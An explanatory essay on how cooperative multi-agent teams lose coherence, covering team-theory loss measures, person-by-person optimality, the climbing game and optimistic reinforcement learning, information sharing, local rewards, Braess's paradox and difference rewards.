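# Local Decisions and Team Goals: How Multi-Agent Systems Lose Coherence and What Hierarchical Control Does About It

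## What it means for a team of agents to act coherently

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment. An agent, in the broad sense common in this field, is anything that observes part of a situation and chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a scheduling program or a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results. The agents in a team share one objective, a single measure of their joint success, while agents in some other systems have opposed interests, as buyers and sellers do. Researchers have studied such teams since at least the early 1960s, as team theory in economics, decentralised control in engineering and, from around 1980, distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of computer science that supplied much of the vocabulary.

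Agents that share an objective can still produce a poor joint result. In *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Jennings gives the example of a team building a house on a budget of £250,000. If each trade works in isolation and does its own part as well as it can, the total cost will probably exceed the budget. Similarly, two mobile robots that have each picked a sensible route can reach a narrow exit at the same moment, collide and block it. This kind of failure is usually called *miscoordination*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats it as the simplest way for cooperation to fail, since everyone involved wants the same thing.

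Teams lose coherence because each agent acts on local information, meaning what it has observed or been told by the time it must act. Jennings points out that agents could avoid all conflict and wasted effort if they had complete knowledge of one another's goals and actions, and unlimited processing power. Real agents have limited processing power, and their communication channels have too little bandwidth to keep every agent fully informed, so each acts on information that is incomplete and may be out of date.

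### Who decides and who sees

A coordinator is an agent that sets goals, limits or tasks for other agents. Control of a team is centralised when one coordinator makes all the decisions that need coordinating. It is decentralised when agents choose for themselves and none can overrule another. Hierarchical control lies between the two. Agents are ranked in levels, and a higher level sets goals or limits for the level below and can overrule it, but leaves the remaining decisions to it.

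A superior in a hierarchy normally has both authority over others and a wider view of the situation, so it is easy to credit one with the benefits of the other. In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, Horling and Lesser (2005) describe the usual arrangement, in which data travel up the tree, so that agents near the top see more, and control flows down. But when they discuss hierarchies that spread decisions over several levels, they list information and authority as separate requirements, and the deciding agent must have both. They also warn that necessary details may be lost if lower levels summarise what they pass up, and that the top agent is overwhelmed if they pass up everything.

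Control over a team and a wide view of its situation don't always go together. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, puts control and information flow on separate axes, and notes that even a decentralised team can broadcast a common picture of the world to all its members, giving them a wide view without putting any of them in command. The contract-net protocol, a method from 1980, comes close to the reverse. A manager agent announces a task, collects bids and awards the task to the best bidder. The manager decides who gets the work, but it does not see what other managers need, and as Horling and Lesser observe, it may tie up an agent that is critical to someone else.

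Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, describe simulated air-traffic control experiments by Cammarata, McArthur and Steeb in which aircraft on conflicting courses chose one of their number to replan. Choosing the plane that knew most about the others' flight plans usually worked well. In very complex situations, though, that plane had more data than it could handle, and the plane with the most room to manoeuvre was a better choice, even if it knew less. An argument that a team needs someone in charge therefore can't rest only on evidence that the team does better when one agent sees everything, because that evidence doesn't show that this agent must be able to give orders.

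### A definition from 1985

In *Increasing Coherence in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (1985), Durfee, Lesser and Corkill defined a team as coherent to the degree that its members' activities make sense given the objective of the whole team. They were working on a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. They named three signs of incoherence: agents needlessly duplicate one another's work, some agents sit idle while others have more than they can manage, and agents send messages that do not improve the joint result.

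"Make sense" is a loose standard, but it can be made more precise by judging one decision at a time. A decision is coherent to the extent that an agent with a complete view of the team's situation would rank the chosen task highly among those available. Suppose a warehouse robot goes to fetch the nearest pallet, unaware that a second robot is already approaching it from the next aisle. Fetching the pallet ranks first on the robot's own information but near the bottom on a complete view, because the trip will achieve nothing. The robot's decision is therefore incoherent, even though it reasoned correctly from what it knew.

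The test makes coherence a matter of degree, which seems right, but it also grades an agent using information the agent did not have, so a low rank does not prove that the agent reasoned badly. The test also works poorly when agents choose at the same time. If both robots set off for the pallet together, an all-seeing judge who ranks each robot's options separately could put the pallet first for both, and both decisions would pass even though the robots would collide. In such cases, the judge should rank combinations of choices.

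### Coherence and its neighbours

In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", whereas cooperation, as they use the word, usually implies shared goals. Activities that do not depend on one another need no coordination. Three workers who need the same machine in a job shop can coordinate by taking turns in order of arrival, keeping to pre-assigned slots, bidding for it or letting a manager decide, whether or not they like each other. *Cooperation as Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) criticizes designers of multi-agent systems for systematically conflating cooperation and coordination. Conflating them is a problem for teams, because a team's members share a goal by definition but may still fail to achieve it.

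Coherence is a property of the result, while coordination is something agents do in the hope of bringing that result about. Jennings gives two examples in which only one of them is present. In the first, a robot sees another heading for exit 2, concludes that exit 1 will be free, and takes it. The other robot was only collecting an item near exit 2 and had always meant to leave by exit 1, so the two obstruct each other despite the coordination. In the second, which Jennings takes from the philosopher John Searle, people sitting in a park run to the same tree when it starts to rain. Their behaviour is coherent but not coordinated, because each is simply trying to stay dry. A troupe of dancers whose choreography brought them to that tree would make the same movements, but theirs would be coordinated. Jennings concludes that an observer generally cannot tell whether agents have coordinated without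 examining their beliefs and intentions. An observer who knows the objective can, however, judge coherence from what the agents did.

Consistency is the absence of contradiction between what different agents believe or plan. The parts of a finished solution must fit together, but some disagreement can be useful while agents are still working toward it. Durfee and colleagues say one aim of a good network is for its members to form local solutions without too much influence from the rest. An agent should not discard important local evidence merely because it conflicts with the network's prevailing interpretation, since "the network might be wrong".

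In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) compared 15 language models, each working in groups of its own copies. They found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its group would do.

Durfee's 1999 chapter, *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, uses "coherence" to mean agents' willingness to work together, and distinguishes it from "competence", their knowledge of how to do so. By these definitions, most of what the 1985 paper called incoherence would be the group's lack of competence. The 1985 sense is more useful for teams because their members are willing to work together from the start.

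### Putting a number on the loss

Team theory supplies a simple measure. Call a set of rules, one for each agent and all designed together before the agents act, a joint rule. Each agent's part tells it what to do for every observation it might make. If $J(\gamma)$ is the average result that the team gets from joint rule $\gamma$, and $J^*$ is the best average that any joint rule could achieve with the same local information, then the team loss is

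$$L(\gamma) = J^* - J(\gamma).$$

For example, suppose an item is equally likely to be in any of nine storage bays, arranged in three rows and three columns. One robot learns the item's row and another learns its column. They cannot exchange messages, and each has time to open only one bay. The manufacturer has programmed both robots to open the bay in their row or column that lies on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Both robots find the item if it is on that diagonal and neither finds it otherwise, so the team succeeds one time in three.

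If each robot picks at random among the three bays it considers possible, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(2/3)^2$, or 5/9. A designer who plans for both robots together can do better still by keeping the row robot on the diagonal and sending the column robot to the bay just below it (or to the top bay, when the diagonal bay is at the bottom). Together they cover six of the nine bays. No joint rule beats this, because a robot that sees only the row can cover just one bay in each row, and a robot that sees only the column can cover just one in each column.

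| Arrangement | Chance of finding the item | Loss against the best joint rule | Loss against pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots open the diagonal bay | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each robot picks at random | 5/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Best joint rule | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Robots share what they know first | 1 | (different information) | 0 |

Each robot finds the item one time in three under all of the first three arrangements, which differ only in how the two robots' choices fit together. The last column compares the team with one that could pool its observations. Any rule that works without messages misses at least a third of the successes possible with pooling. A report of a team loss should therefore specify the benchmark, because a loss measured against pooled information combines the loss from keeping observations separate with the loss from bad rules. The 1985 test also combines the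 two. Even under the best joint rule, at least one robot always opens an empty bay, and a judge who knew where the item was would rank that choice last.

In practice $J^*$ is often unknown. An agent with ten possible observations and five actions has $5^{10}$ possible rules, nearly ten million, and three such agents have about $9 \times 10^{20}$ joint rules, too many to list. Better methods avoid listing them all, but *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2002 result by Bernstein and colleagues that the exact problem can be intractable even when the team acts for a limited number of steps. Outside a laboratory, the designer also seldom knows the probabilities. Jennings adds a more practical objection, from Corkill and Lesser, that even in a modest community, finding the optimal division of work takes far more computation and messages than the improvement justifies.

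Experimenters avoid this problem by building tasks with a known answer. Li and colleagues made 65 decision problems that a single agent can solve when it has all the facts. Single agents given all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each held only some of the facts, but could talk, did so 30.1% of the time. Park and colleagues did something similar with legal, financial, medical and software documents, first isolating a minimal set of facts sufficient for the right decision. Spreading these facts over a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. Both studies apply the complete-view idea of 1985 to a team's final decision rather than to each choice along the way. However, the single agent's result only approximates the best achievable one. Every problem in Li and colleagues' set has a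 correct answer, so their groups scored almost 70 points below a perfect score, compared with about 50 below the single agents. Park and colleagues also caution that their gap reflects everything that changes between the two conditions, including how the final decision is made, so it does not measure the effect of dividing the facts alone.

### Cases that strain the definition

Duplicate work can be a sign of incoherence, but whether it is a fault depends on the team's objective and on what else the agents could have been doing. Durfee and colleagues list duplicating tasks among the general goals of cooperation, as a way to make success more likely, alongside reducing useless repetition. Suppose two robots are looking for an object that is in area A with probability 0.8 and otherwise in area B, and a robot searching the right area notices the object half the time. If both search A, they find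 it with probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, compared with 0.5 if they split up. With better sensors that notice the object nine times in ten, splitting up is the better choice, with a probability of 0.9 compared with 0.79 for searching A twice. These figures assume that the robots miss things independently. If the same fog blinds both, the second search of A adds nothing.

A team can also succeed by luck. The two robots with the diagonal habit find their item in a third of all trials, and in those trials the only visible sign of a problem might be that both opened the same bay. One success is only twice as likely under the best joint rule as under that habit, so it is weak evidence that a team is coherent. The team loss avoids this problem because it compares averages. A single run therefore can't show whether a team is coherent, and experiments need repetition (Li and colleagues ran each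 problem ten times per model).

The hardest case is a team in which everyone follows the same bad plan. In one problem from the study by Li and colleagues, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill, East Town or West City. Seven facts known to all of them make North Hill look unattractive. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, such as that the river is just below the bridge to West City, or that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these private facts rule out the bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill. On this problem and two others like it, agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73.3% of the time when each had every fact, but 23.3% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had to discuss the choice. In those discussions, they tended to settle on what they all already knew. *Consilience* (2026)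 describes the more general danger that agents that deliberate can amplify one another's errors or converge too early on a persuasive but wrong conclusion.

A group that has agreed on the tunnel may show none of the three signs. Nobody is idle, nobody repeats another's work, and the messages are few and to the point. But the 1985 definition also requires the activities to make sense given the objective, and an agent with a complete view would rank the tunnel last. The three signs therefore reveal friction between agents but can miss a team that works together well on a bad plan. It seems fair to call that team incoherent as long as its members held, between them, the facts that showed the plan was bad. If no agent had known about the fire that blocks a truck at the tunnel, or about the dam, pooling everything they knew would not have helped, and the loss against pooled information would be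 zero. The plan would be just as bad, but because of the team's ignorance rather than the way its members acted together.

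## How choices that look right locally can fail the team

A team can do badly even if every agent wants only the team's success and reasons without error. This can happen because one agent has information that the others lack, as in the evacuation problem. It can also happen when every agent knows enough but they haven't agreed on who will do what, so choices that are each sensible don't fit together. Giving the agents more information may not help at all with this second problem. Both losses can be measured in a small example.

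### Two robots and three sites

Two robots, A and B, each have time to visit one site. North is worth 10 points to the team, South 6 and West 4, and each site counts only once, even if both robots visit it. Rubble blocks North with probability 0.2, and a robot that goes there when it is blocked scores nothing. Only A can see whether North is open, and the robots cannot exchange messages.

Let each robot head for the site that looks best to it. A goes North if it is open and South if it isn't. B can't see North, but an 80% chance of 10 points is worth 8 on average, which beats 6, so B always goes North. When North is open, both robots arrive there and the team collects 10. When it is blocked, A collects 6 at South and B collects nothing. The team therefore expects

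$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2.$$

Now give the robots a joint rule: B takes South, while A takes North, or West if North is blocked. The team collects 16 points when North is open and 10 when it is blocked, so it expects

$$0.8 \times 16 + 0.2 \times 10 = 14.8.$$

A planner who saw everything and steered both robots could do no better, since 16 and 10 are the most that two robots can collect in those two situations. B's blindness therefore does not lower the team's score, and the whole loss of 5.6 points comes from the robots' lack of agreement. Telling B what A sees would not recover any of that loss, because both robots would go North when it is open and South when it is blocked, and the team would still expect 9.2 points.

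Information starts to matter if we make the designer's problem slightly harder by adding a fourth site, East, worth 3, and letting rubble also block South with probability 0.2, independently of North. Only B can see whether South is blocked. Under the best joint rule, A takes North, B takes South, and either robot goes West if it sees that its own site is blocked.

| Situation | Probability | Best joint rule | Full information |
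|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites open | 0.64 | 16 | 16 |
| Only North blocked | 0.16 | 10 | 10 |
| Only South blocked | 0.16 | 14 | 14 |
| Both sites blocked | 0.04 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | | 14.24 | 14.36 |

Under the best rule available to them, the robots lose points only when both sites are blocked, because both then go West and leave East unvisited. Making East the fallback for B would prevent this, but the average would fall to 14.20. The team would gain three points when both sites are blocked but lose one whenever only South is blocked, which happens four times as often.

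For a team that already follows this rule, messages about blocked sites raise the average score by at most 0.12 points per trial. If sending them would lower the score by more than that, the robots should not send them. Robots without a joint rule, each heading for the site that looks best, would average 8.96 points per trial. Sharing everything they see would raise this to 9.12, while adopting the best joint rule and sharing nothing would raise it to 14.24.

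Those proportions are specific to the example. In the problem of the nine storage bays, pooling what the robots knew raised the chance of success from two thirds to certainty, which agreement alone could not have done. The limit of 0.12 also applies only to a team that already has a joint rule. Without one, exchanging plans can supply agreement as well as information. A message from A that it is going North is then very valuable, because B can respond by going South.

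### Rules that no agent can improve alone

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory in the 1950s and 1960s to study problems of this kind. They asked what each member of an organisation should know and do when everyone shares one payoff and so has no conflicts of interest. A team decision problem consists of an uncertain state of the world, an observation and a set of possible actions for each agent, and a payoff that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. The solution is the joint rule with the highest average payoff $J$.

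Finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computation, so designers often settle for an easier test. They hold everyone else's part of the rule fixed and ask whether one agent could raise the average by changing its own part. If no agent can, the joint rule is *person-by-person optimal*:

$$J(\gamma_i, \gamma_{-i}) \ge J(\gamma_i', \gamma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \gamma_i',$$

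where $\gamma_i$ is agent $i$'s part and $\gamma_{-i}$ stands for the parts of all the others.

The best joint rule always passes this test, but worse rules can pass it too. In the three-site problem, suppose B always goes North and A always goes South. The team averages 14.0 points. A cannot improve on this alone, because South is the best remaining site whether or not North is open. B cannot either, because North is worth 8 points on average and West only 4. A better rule averages 14.8, but the robots can reach it only by changing together. If only A switches to its part of that rule, the average drops to 8.8, because both robots go North whenever it is open. If only B switches, both go South and the team gets 6.

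Whether a team gets stuck can depend on who moves first. The robots earn an average of 9.2 when each takes the site that looks best. If B revises its part first, it moves to South and the average rises to 14.0. A then changes its fallback from South to West, which completes the best rule. If A revises first, it moves to South and stays there. The average is again 14.0, but neither robot can improve it further alone. The result is worst if both revise at once. Each responds correctly to what the other was doing before, so both go South and collect 6. In the next round both head for North, with A still diverting to West if North is blocked, and they average 8.8. Then both go South again, and they keep alternating between these two outcomes.

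Radner proved in 1962 that this trap disappears under certain conditions. Roughly, the agents must choose quantities on a continuous scale, no agent's action may affect what another observes, and the team's payoff must be smooth and concave, like a hill with one summit. Then, if no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own choice alone, the team's combined choices are the best possible. The guarantee does not cover choices between separate sites, because those are not on a continuous scale.

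Even agents that predict each other accurately can fail the team. In *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2014) give the example of two agents on a grid, each standing next to a cell worth 15 points to it. Between them is a corner cell worth 10. Agents that meet in one cell earn twice the sum of their individual rewards, so meeting in the corner would earn the team 40. But an agent that expects its partner to take the 15 points will take its own, because going to the corner alone would cut the team's total from 30 to 25. An agent that expects its partner to reason this way will do the same, and so on through any number of levels. Every prediction is correct, yet the team earns 30 instead of 40. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' remedy was to let the agents at the lowest level of reasoning learn by trial and error, so that they could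 discover the 40-point outcome.

A joint rule such as "B takes South" also requires that each robot can tell whether it is A or B. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) studies teams in which all agents must run the same program. In its simplest example, two agents choose between two actions, and the team receives a penalty of 1 if they choose alike. Agents with different programs can avoid the penalty. Agents with the same program always choose alike if it has no randomness, but tossing a coin lowers the average penalty to 0.5. Teams normally lose nothing by ruling out random choices, so the coin helps here only because the agents are interchangeable. For the same reason, the two storage robots did better picking at random than when both followed the diagonal.

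### The climbing game

The designer of a real team often doesn't know the payoffs, and may let the agents discover them by reinforcement learning. Each agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested whether agents that learn at the same time find the best combination of actions. In their *climbing game*, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward the table shows for that pair. The table also gives each action's average reward when the partner acts at random.

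| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| A plays a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| A plays a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| B's average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

Each agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each of its own actions earns. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that reward:

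$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. At first the agents act almost at random, so their estimates approach the averages in the table. Only a2 looks worthwhile to A, and only b2 to B. As the agents begin to act on their estimates, they settle on a2 and b2 and earn 5, although 11 is available. The action a0 is half of the best combination, but its estimate mixes the 11 with the −30 that A received whenever B happened to play b1.

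The agents usually don't stay at 5. While A keeps playing a2, B finds that b1 earns 6. Once B has switched, A finds that a1 earns 7, and they stay there. Claus and Boutilier proved that learners of this type almost surely end at a person-by-person optimal combination if they keep trying every action, but less and less often. The combinations that earn 7 and 11 are both person-by-person optimal, but the one that earns 5 is not. Convergence can be slow because each switch depends on an exploratory move, and those become rarer with time. A learner that stops exploring too early may never leave 5.

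Leaving the reward of 7 is much harder, because an agent that switches alone lowers it to −30. If B had settled on b1 and began to mix in some b0, it would have to play b0 in more than about 77% of rounds before a0 became A's best choice. At lower rates, A does better with a1 or the safe a2.

Claus and Boutilier also let some agents see each other's actions, so that they learned the value of every combination rather than only of their own actions. These agents did little better. An agent that knows about the 11 still weighs a0 by how often its partner has been playing b0, and the partner does the same. In a related game, where the best combinations paid 10 and mismatched attempts at them brought a penalty, such agents could know all the payoffs and still stay at a combination worth 2, because they lacked agreement on a better one.

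### Learning to be optimistic

Researchers now call this failure *relative overgeneralization*, in which an agent judges an action by how it turns out with partners that have not yet learned their own parts. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) traces remedies back to 2000, nearly all of which make agents optimistic. In Lauer and Riedmiller's original version, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value after a good result and ignores disappointing ones, so the estimate approaches the best reward the action can bring. In the climbing game, these rewards are 11, 7 and 6 for A's actions and 11, 7 and 5 for B's, so both agents choose the action that can bring 11. Later versions give bad results less weight than good ones, or are lenient toward them early in training and less so as the partner improves.

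For a long time these remedies had little effect on mainstream research. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on the climbing game, in episodes of 25 rounds. Agents score 175 if they always earn 7 per round and 275 if they always earn 11. The nine algorithms averaged between 170 and 195, and simple independent learners scored highest. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, their results over five runs are consistent with two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5. So some runs did find the best combination, but apparently by luck.

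Zhao and colleagues raised the score from 175 to 275 by modifying a standard algorithm, MAPPO. MAPPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse, and they set all the "worse" signals to zero. Two methods designed to make agents explore more widely also scored 175, so the problem was not simply that agents failed to try the right actions. On 19 larger tasks, including simulated robot bodies with separately controlled joints and a cooking game, the optimistic version beat strong competing methods on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the information it discards.

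More data would not have the same effect. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) points out that if the average direction of improvement leads agents to a worse solution, they will settle there even when their samples contain no error. The way agents evaluate what they see has to change instead.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) supplied a theory of how to do this. Its agents average $e^{\beta r}$ instead of the reward $r$, where a larger $\beta$ means more optimism. With $\beta = 0.2$, the 11 in the climbing game becomes about 9, a zero becomes 1, and the −30 becomes almost 0. Against a random partner, A's three actions then average 3.34, 1.69 and 2.35, and B's average 3.34, 2.46 and 1.57. Both agents would start with the action that leads to 11, as they would for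 any $\beta$ above roughly 0.13.

In a small grid world built to contain the same trap, Zhang and colleagues' optimistic agents spent most of their time at the best location, whereas ordinary ones gathered at a safer but less rewarding one. On a harder task, in which two agents balance a ball on a table, the optimistic agents scored only slightly higher than ordinary independent learners, with 169.2 points compared with 167.1. Their results also varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 4.1. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much experience their algorithms need and how to combine them with the most widely used methods.

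Agents that train together and use optimism can therefore solve the original climbing game, but optimism can mislead them when rewards are partly random. An action that yields a reward of 50 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise will look like a 50 to an agent that ignores low rewards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work. Deep learning methods that estimate values also tend to overestimate them, and optimism can worsen the error. *QSIM* (2026), whose tests still include small matrix games, instead lowers these estimates. In one difficult scenario from the video game StarCraft, this raised a standard algorithm's win rate from 38.3% to 75.6%.

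Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between equally good combinations. Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic agents did poorly in the game with two combinations worth 10, because each agent could hope for a different one. Agents that also considered what their partner was likely to do reached a best combination every time. More generally, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating a team as a single decision-maker gives the right value for the best joint action but, if several joint actions are equally good, doesn't specify which one each agent will select.

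Agents that learn together can settle such ties through repeated play. In Claus and Boutilier's simplest game, pairs quickly settled on one of two equally good combinations, each in about half the trials. But the choice is arbitrary and may not work with a different partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) gives the example of two agents that start on opposite sides of a grid and must reach different destinations. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. A red agent from one pair and a blue agent from the other then get in each other's way. Training across many different environments reduced the problem, apparently because the agents could no longer rely on one convention.

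Caution may even be the better policy with unfamiliar partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained to be averse to risk cooperate more reliably with new partners. This is consistent with the results for optimism. In the climbing game, an agent should try for the payoff of 11 if its partner is learning alongside it and can come to match its choice, but it should choose a2 if the partner will always act at random.

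### Tracking vehicles with overlapping sensors

In Durfee, Lesser and Corkill's 1985 experiments, agents had to interpret a situation as well as act on it. Several simulated processing nodes received signals from acoustic sensors, each covering part of an area, and had to work out together how vehicles had moved across the whole area. Each node combined signals into short stretches of track, extended them and exchanged results with other nodes. The signals varied in strength, and the sensors' ranges overlapped.

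Some of the incoherence arose inside a single node. A node working alone found the solution much sooner when it grouped its steps into plans that served a longer-term aim than when it chose one step at a time. This test involved no other nodes, so it provides little evidence about teams. But the problem resembles that of the two robots, because steps that each looked like the best available added up to a poor way of working.

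With several nodes, the failure looked more like two robots both going North. Each node gave priority to strong signals because they were likely to produce confident results. Nodes with overlapping sensors therefore repeated one another's work on the strong data and neglected the weak data that the team needed for its answer. A node could not detect this from its own task list, because the strong data was the most promising item on it and the list did not show what neighbouring nodes were about to do.

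Durfee and colleagues also found that the nodes could send considerably fewer messages without taking longer to reach the solution. This suggests that adding more communication would not necessarily help.

### When sharing makes things worse

Unnecessary messages waste bandwidth, but sharing can also do direct harm. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*, trained three agents to find their way through a small grid of connected rooms. Two had the same destination and the third had a different one. To share what it had learned, each agent regularly moved its neural network's settings slightly towards the average of the others'.

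Agents that shared with everyone did worse overall than agents that learned alone. In successful runs, sharing with everyone cut the first agent's average from 243 steps to 214, but raised the second's from 178 to 223 and the third's from 166 to 179. The standard deviations across runs were around 100 steps, so the exact differences deserve little weight. Du and colleagues attribute the worse results to agents absorbing lessons meant for a different destination. When only agents with the same destination could share, the first two averaged 126 and 101 steps. The third had nobody to share with and averaged 166, the same as when it learned alone.

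The agents had two different goals, so they were not quite a team in the sense of a group with a single objective. They also exchanged learned habits rather than observations, and had no collisions to avoid because several could occupy the same cell. But sharing did not always help even when agents had the same goal. When Du and colleagues added a fourth agent with the same destination as the third, the new agent needed 87 steps on its own and 101 when sharing only with nearby agents that had the same goal. They suggest that the slower third agent, which started farther from the destination, had passed on its poorer habits.

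## When agents pursue local goals in place of the team's

The agents described so far have mostly judged their choices by the team's result, but designers often give each agent a narrower goal to stand in for it. A network router minimises the delay of its own packets, a purchasing department keeps to a target price per part, and a language-model agent tries to score well on its subtask. In some systems a manager agent sets these goals. An agent can meet its goal and still leave the team worse off, as when the purchasing department saves money on parts that later stop the production line.

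### Why designers use local goals

Local goals are easier to measure than the team's. A router can time its own packets, but it is usually infeasible to tell every router the whole network's throughput at each step, as Wolpert and Tumer (2011) point out in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*.

Local goals also make learning faster. In a simple example, $n$ agents each choose between a right action and a wrong one, and the team score is the share of agents that chose right. An agent that sees its own result can learn which action is right in one try. If the agents see only the team score, each trial gives them one of just $n+1$ possible numbers, which is very little information about $n$ separate choices. Bagnell and Ng's *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* proves that any learner restricted to the team score needs, in the worst case, at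 least about $0.32\,n/\ln(n+1)$ trials to get reliably within 5% of the best result. For 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that bound is about 2,800 days.

If a learner has access to every agent's local reward, the number of trials it needs can grow with only the logarithm of $n$, provided each agent directly affects just a few neighbours. The learner in this result gathers all the local rewards, builds a model of the whole system and then looks for the joint rule with the highest total reward. Agents that each simply maximise their own reward have no such guarantee. Bagnell and Ng tested such agents on a simulated ring of computers, in which a crash makes the neighbouring machines more likely to fail. They learned much faster than agents trained on the total reward, but nothing ensures that agents maximising their own reward settle on the behaviour that is best for the team.

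### A shortcut that makes every journey longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road slows everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers make the same journey each morning and can choose between two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts on a wide road and continues on a narrow one, with the same travel times for each type of road. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 in all.

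The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time at all, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so each driver does best to use both narrow roads whatever the others do. Every trip now takes 80 minutes. No driver can shorten the trip by switching routes alone, because either old route would take 85.

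The drivers may know all of this and still end up with 80-minute journeys. Each driver who joins a narrow road adds a hundredth of a minute to the journey of everyone already on it, and a driver who cares only about their own travel time ignores that delay.

| Drivers already using the shortcut | Average journey (minutes) | Time the next driver saves by joining | Total time the others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
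| 0 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 2,000 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| 3,999 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |

The shortcut therefore helps when a limited number of drivers use it. Until 500 drivers use it, each newcomer saves more time than the others lose, and the average falls to about 64.7 minutes, the lowest possible. After that, newcomers still save time, but the others lose more than they save. In the best assignment, the 500 drivers on the shortcut arrive after 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is longer than before the shortcut opened. A team with a single objective can accept that, but drivers with their own goals won't, because any one of the 3,500 could save more than 22 minutes by taking the shortcut too.

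Researchers measure this kind of loss by the *price of anarchy*, the total cost when each agent pursues its own goal divided by the lowest possible total cost. If there are several stable outcomes, they usually use the worst. In this example, the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 in any road network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. The example would reach this limit if the wide roads took 40 minutes instead of 45. Selfish drivers would still take 80 minutes, while the best assignment would ignore the shortcut and take 60.

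When delays are not linear, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes $x^{20}$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so selfish drivers all choose it and take an hour. Sending a tenth of them by the first road would cut the average to less than 13 minutes. Roughgarden and Tardos found that in such cases selfish drivers still spend no more total time than twice as many drivers would under the best assignment. That is a reason to build more capacity, but it is little help in judging how badly a given network is doing.

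### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Local goals can sum to the team's goal and still not be aligned with it, as with the drivers, whose travel times add up to the total the team wants to minimise. Under Wolpert and Tumer's stricter test, an agent's private goal is aligned with the team's if any change the agent makes alone improves the private goal exactly when it improves the team's result.

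Rewarding every agent with the full team result passes this test trivially. So does a *difference reward*, which pays each agent the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $z$ is everything the agents do, $z_{-i}$ is the same record with agent $i$ removed, and $G$ is the team's result. $D_i$ is aligned with $G$ because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change in $i$'s behaviour alters $D_i$ by exactly as much as it alters $G$. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

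When the two robots both go to North, whose 10 points count only once, each earns nothing because the team would still collect those points without it. A robot that moves to South earns 6, which is what the team gains. Splitting the 10 points between the robots at North can keep them from moving when a move would help the team. If the only other site were West, worth 4, neither robot would give up its 5 points to go there, although the team would gain 4.

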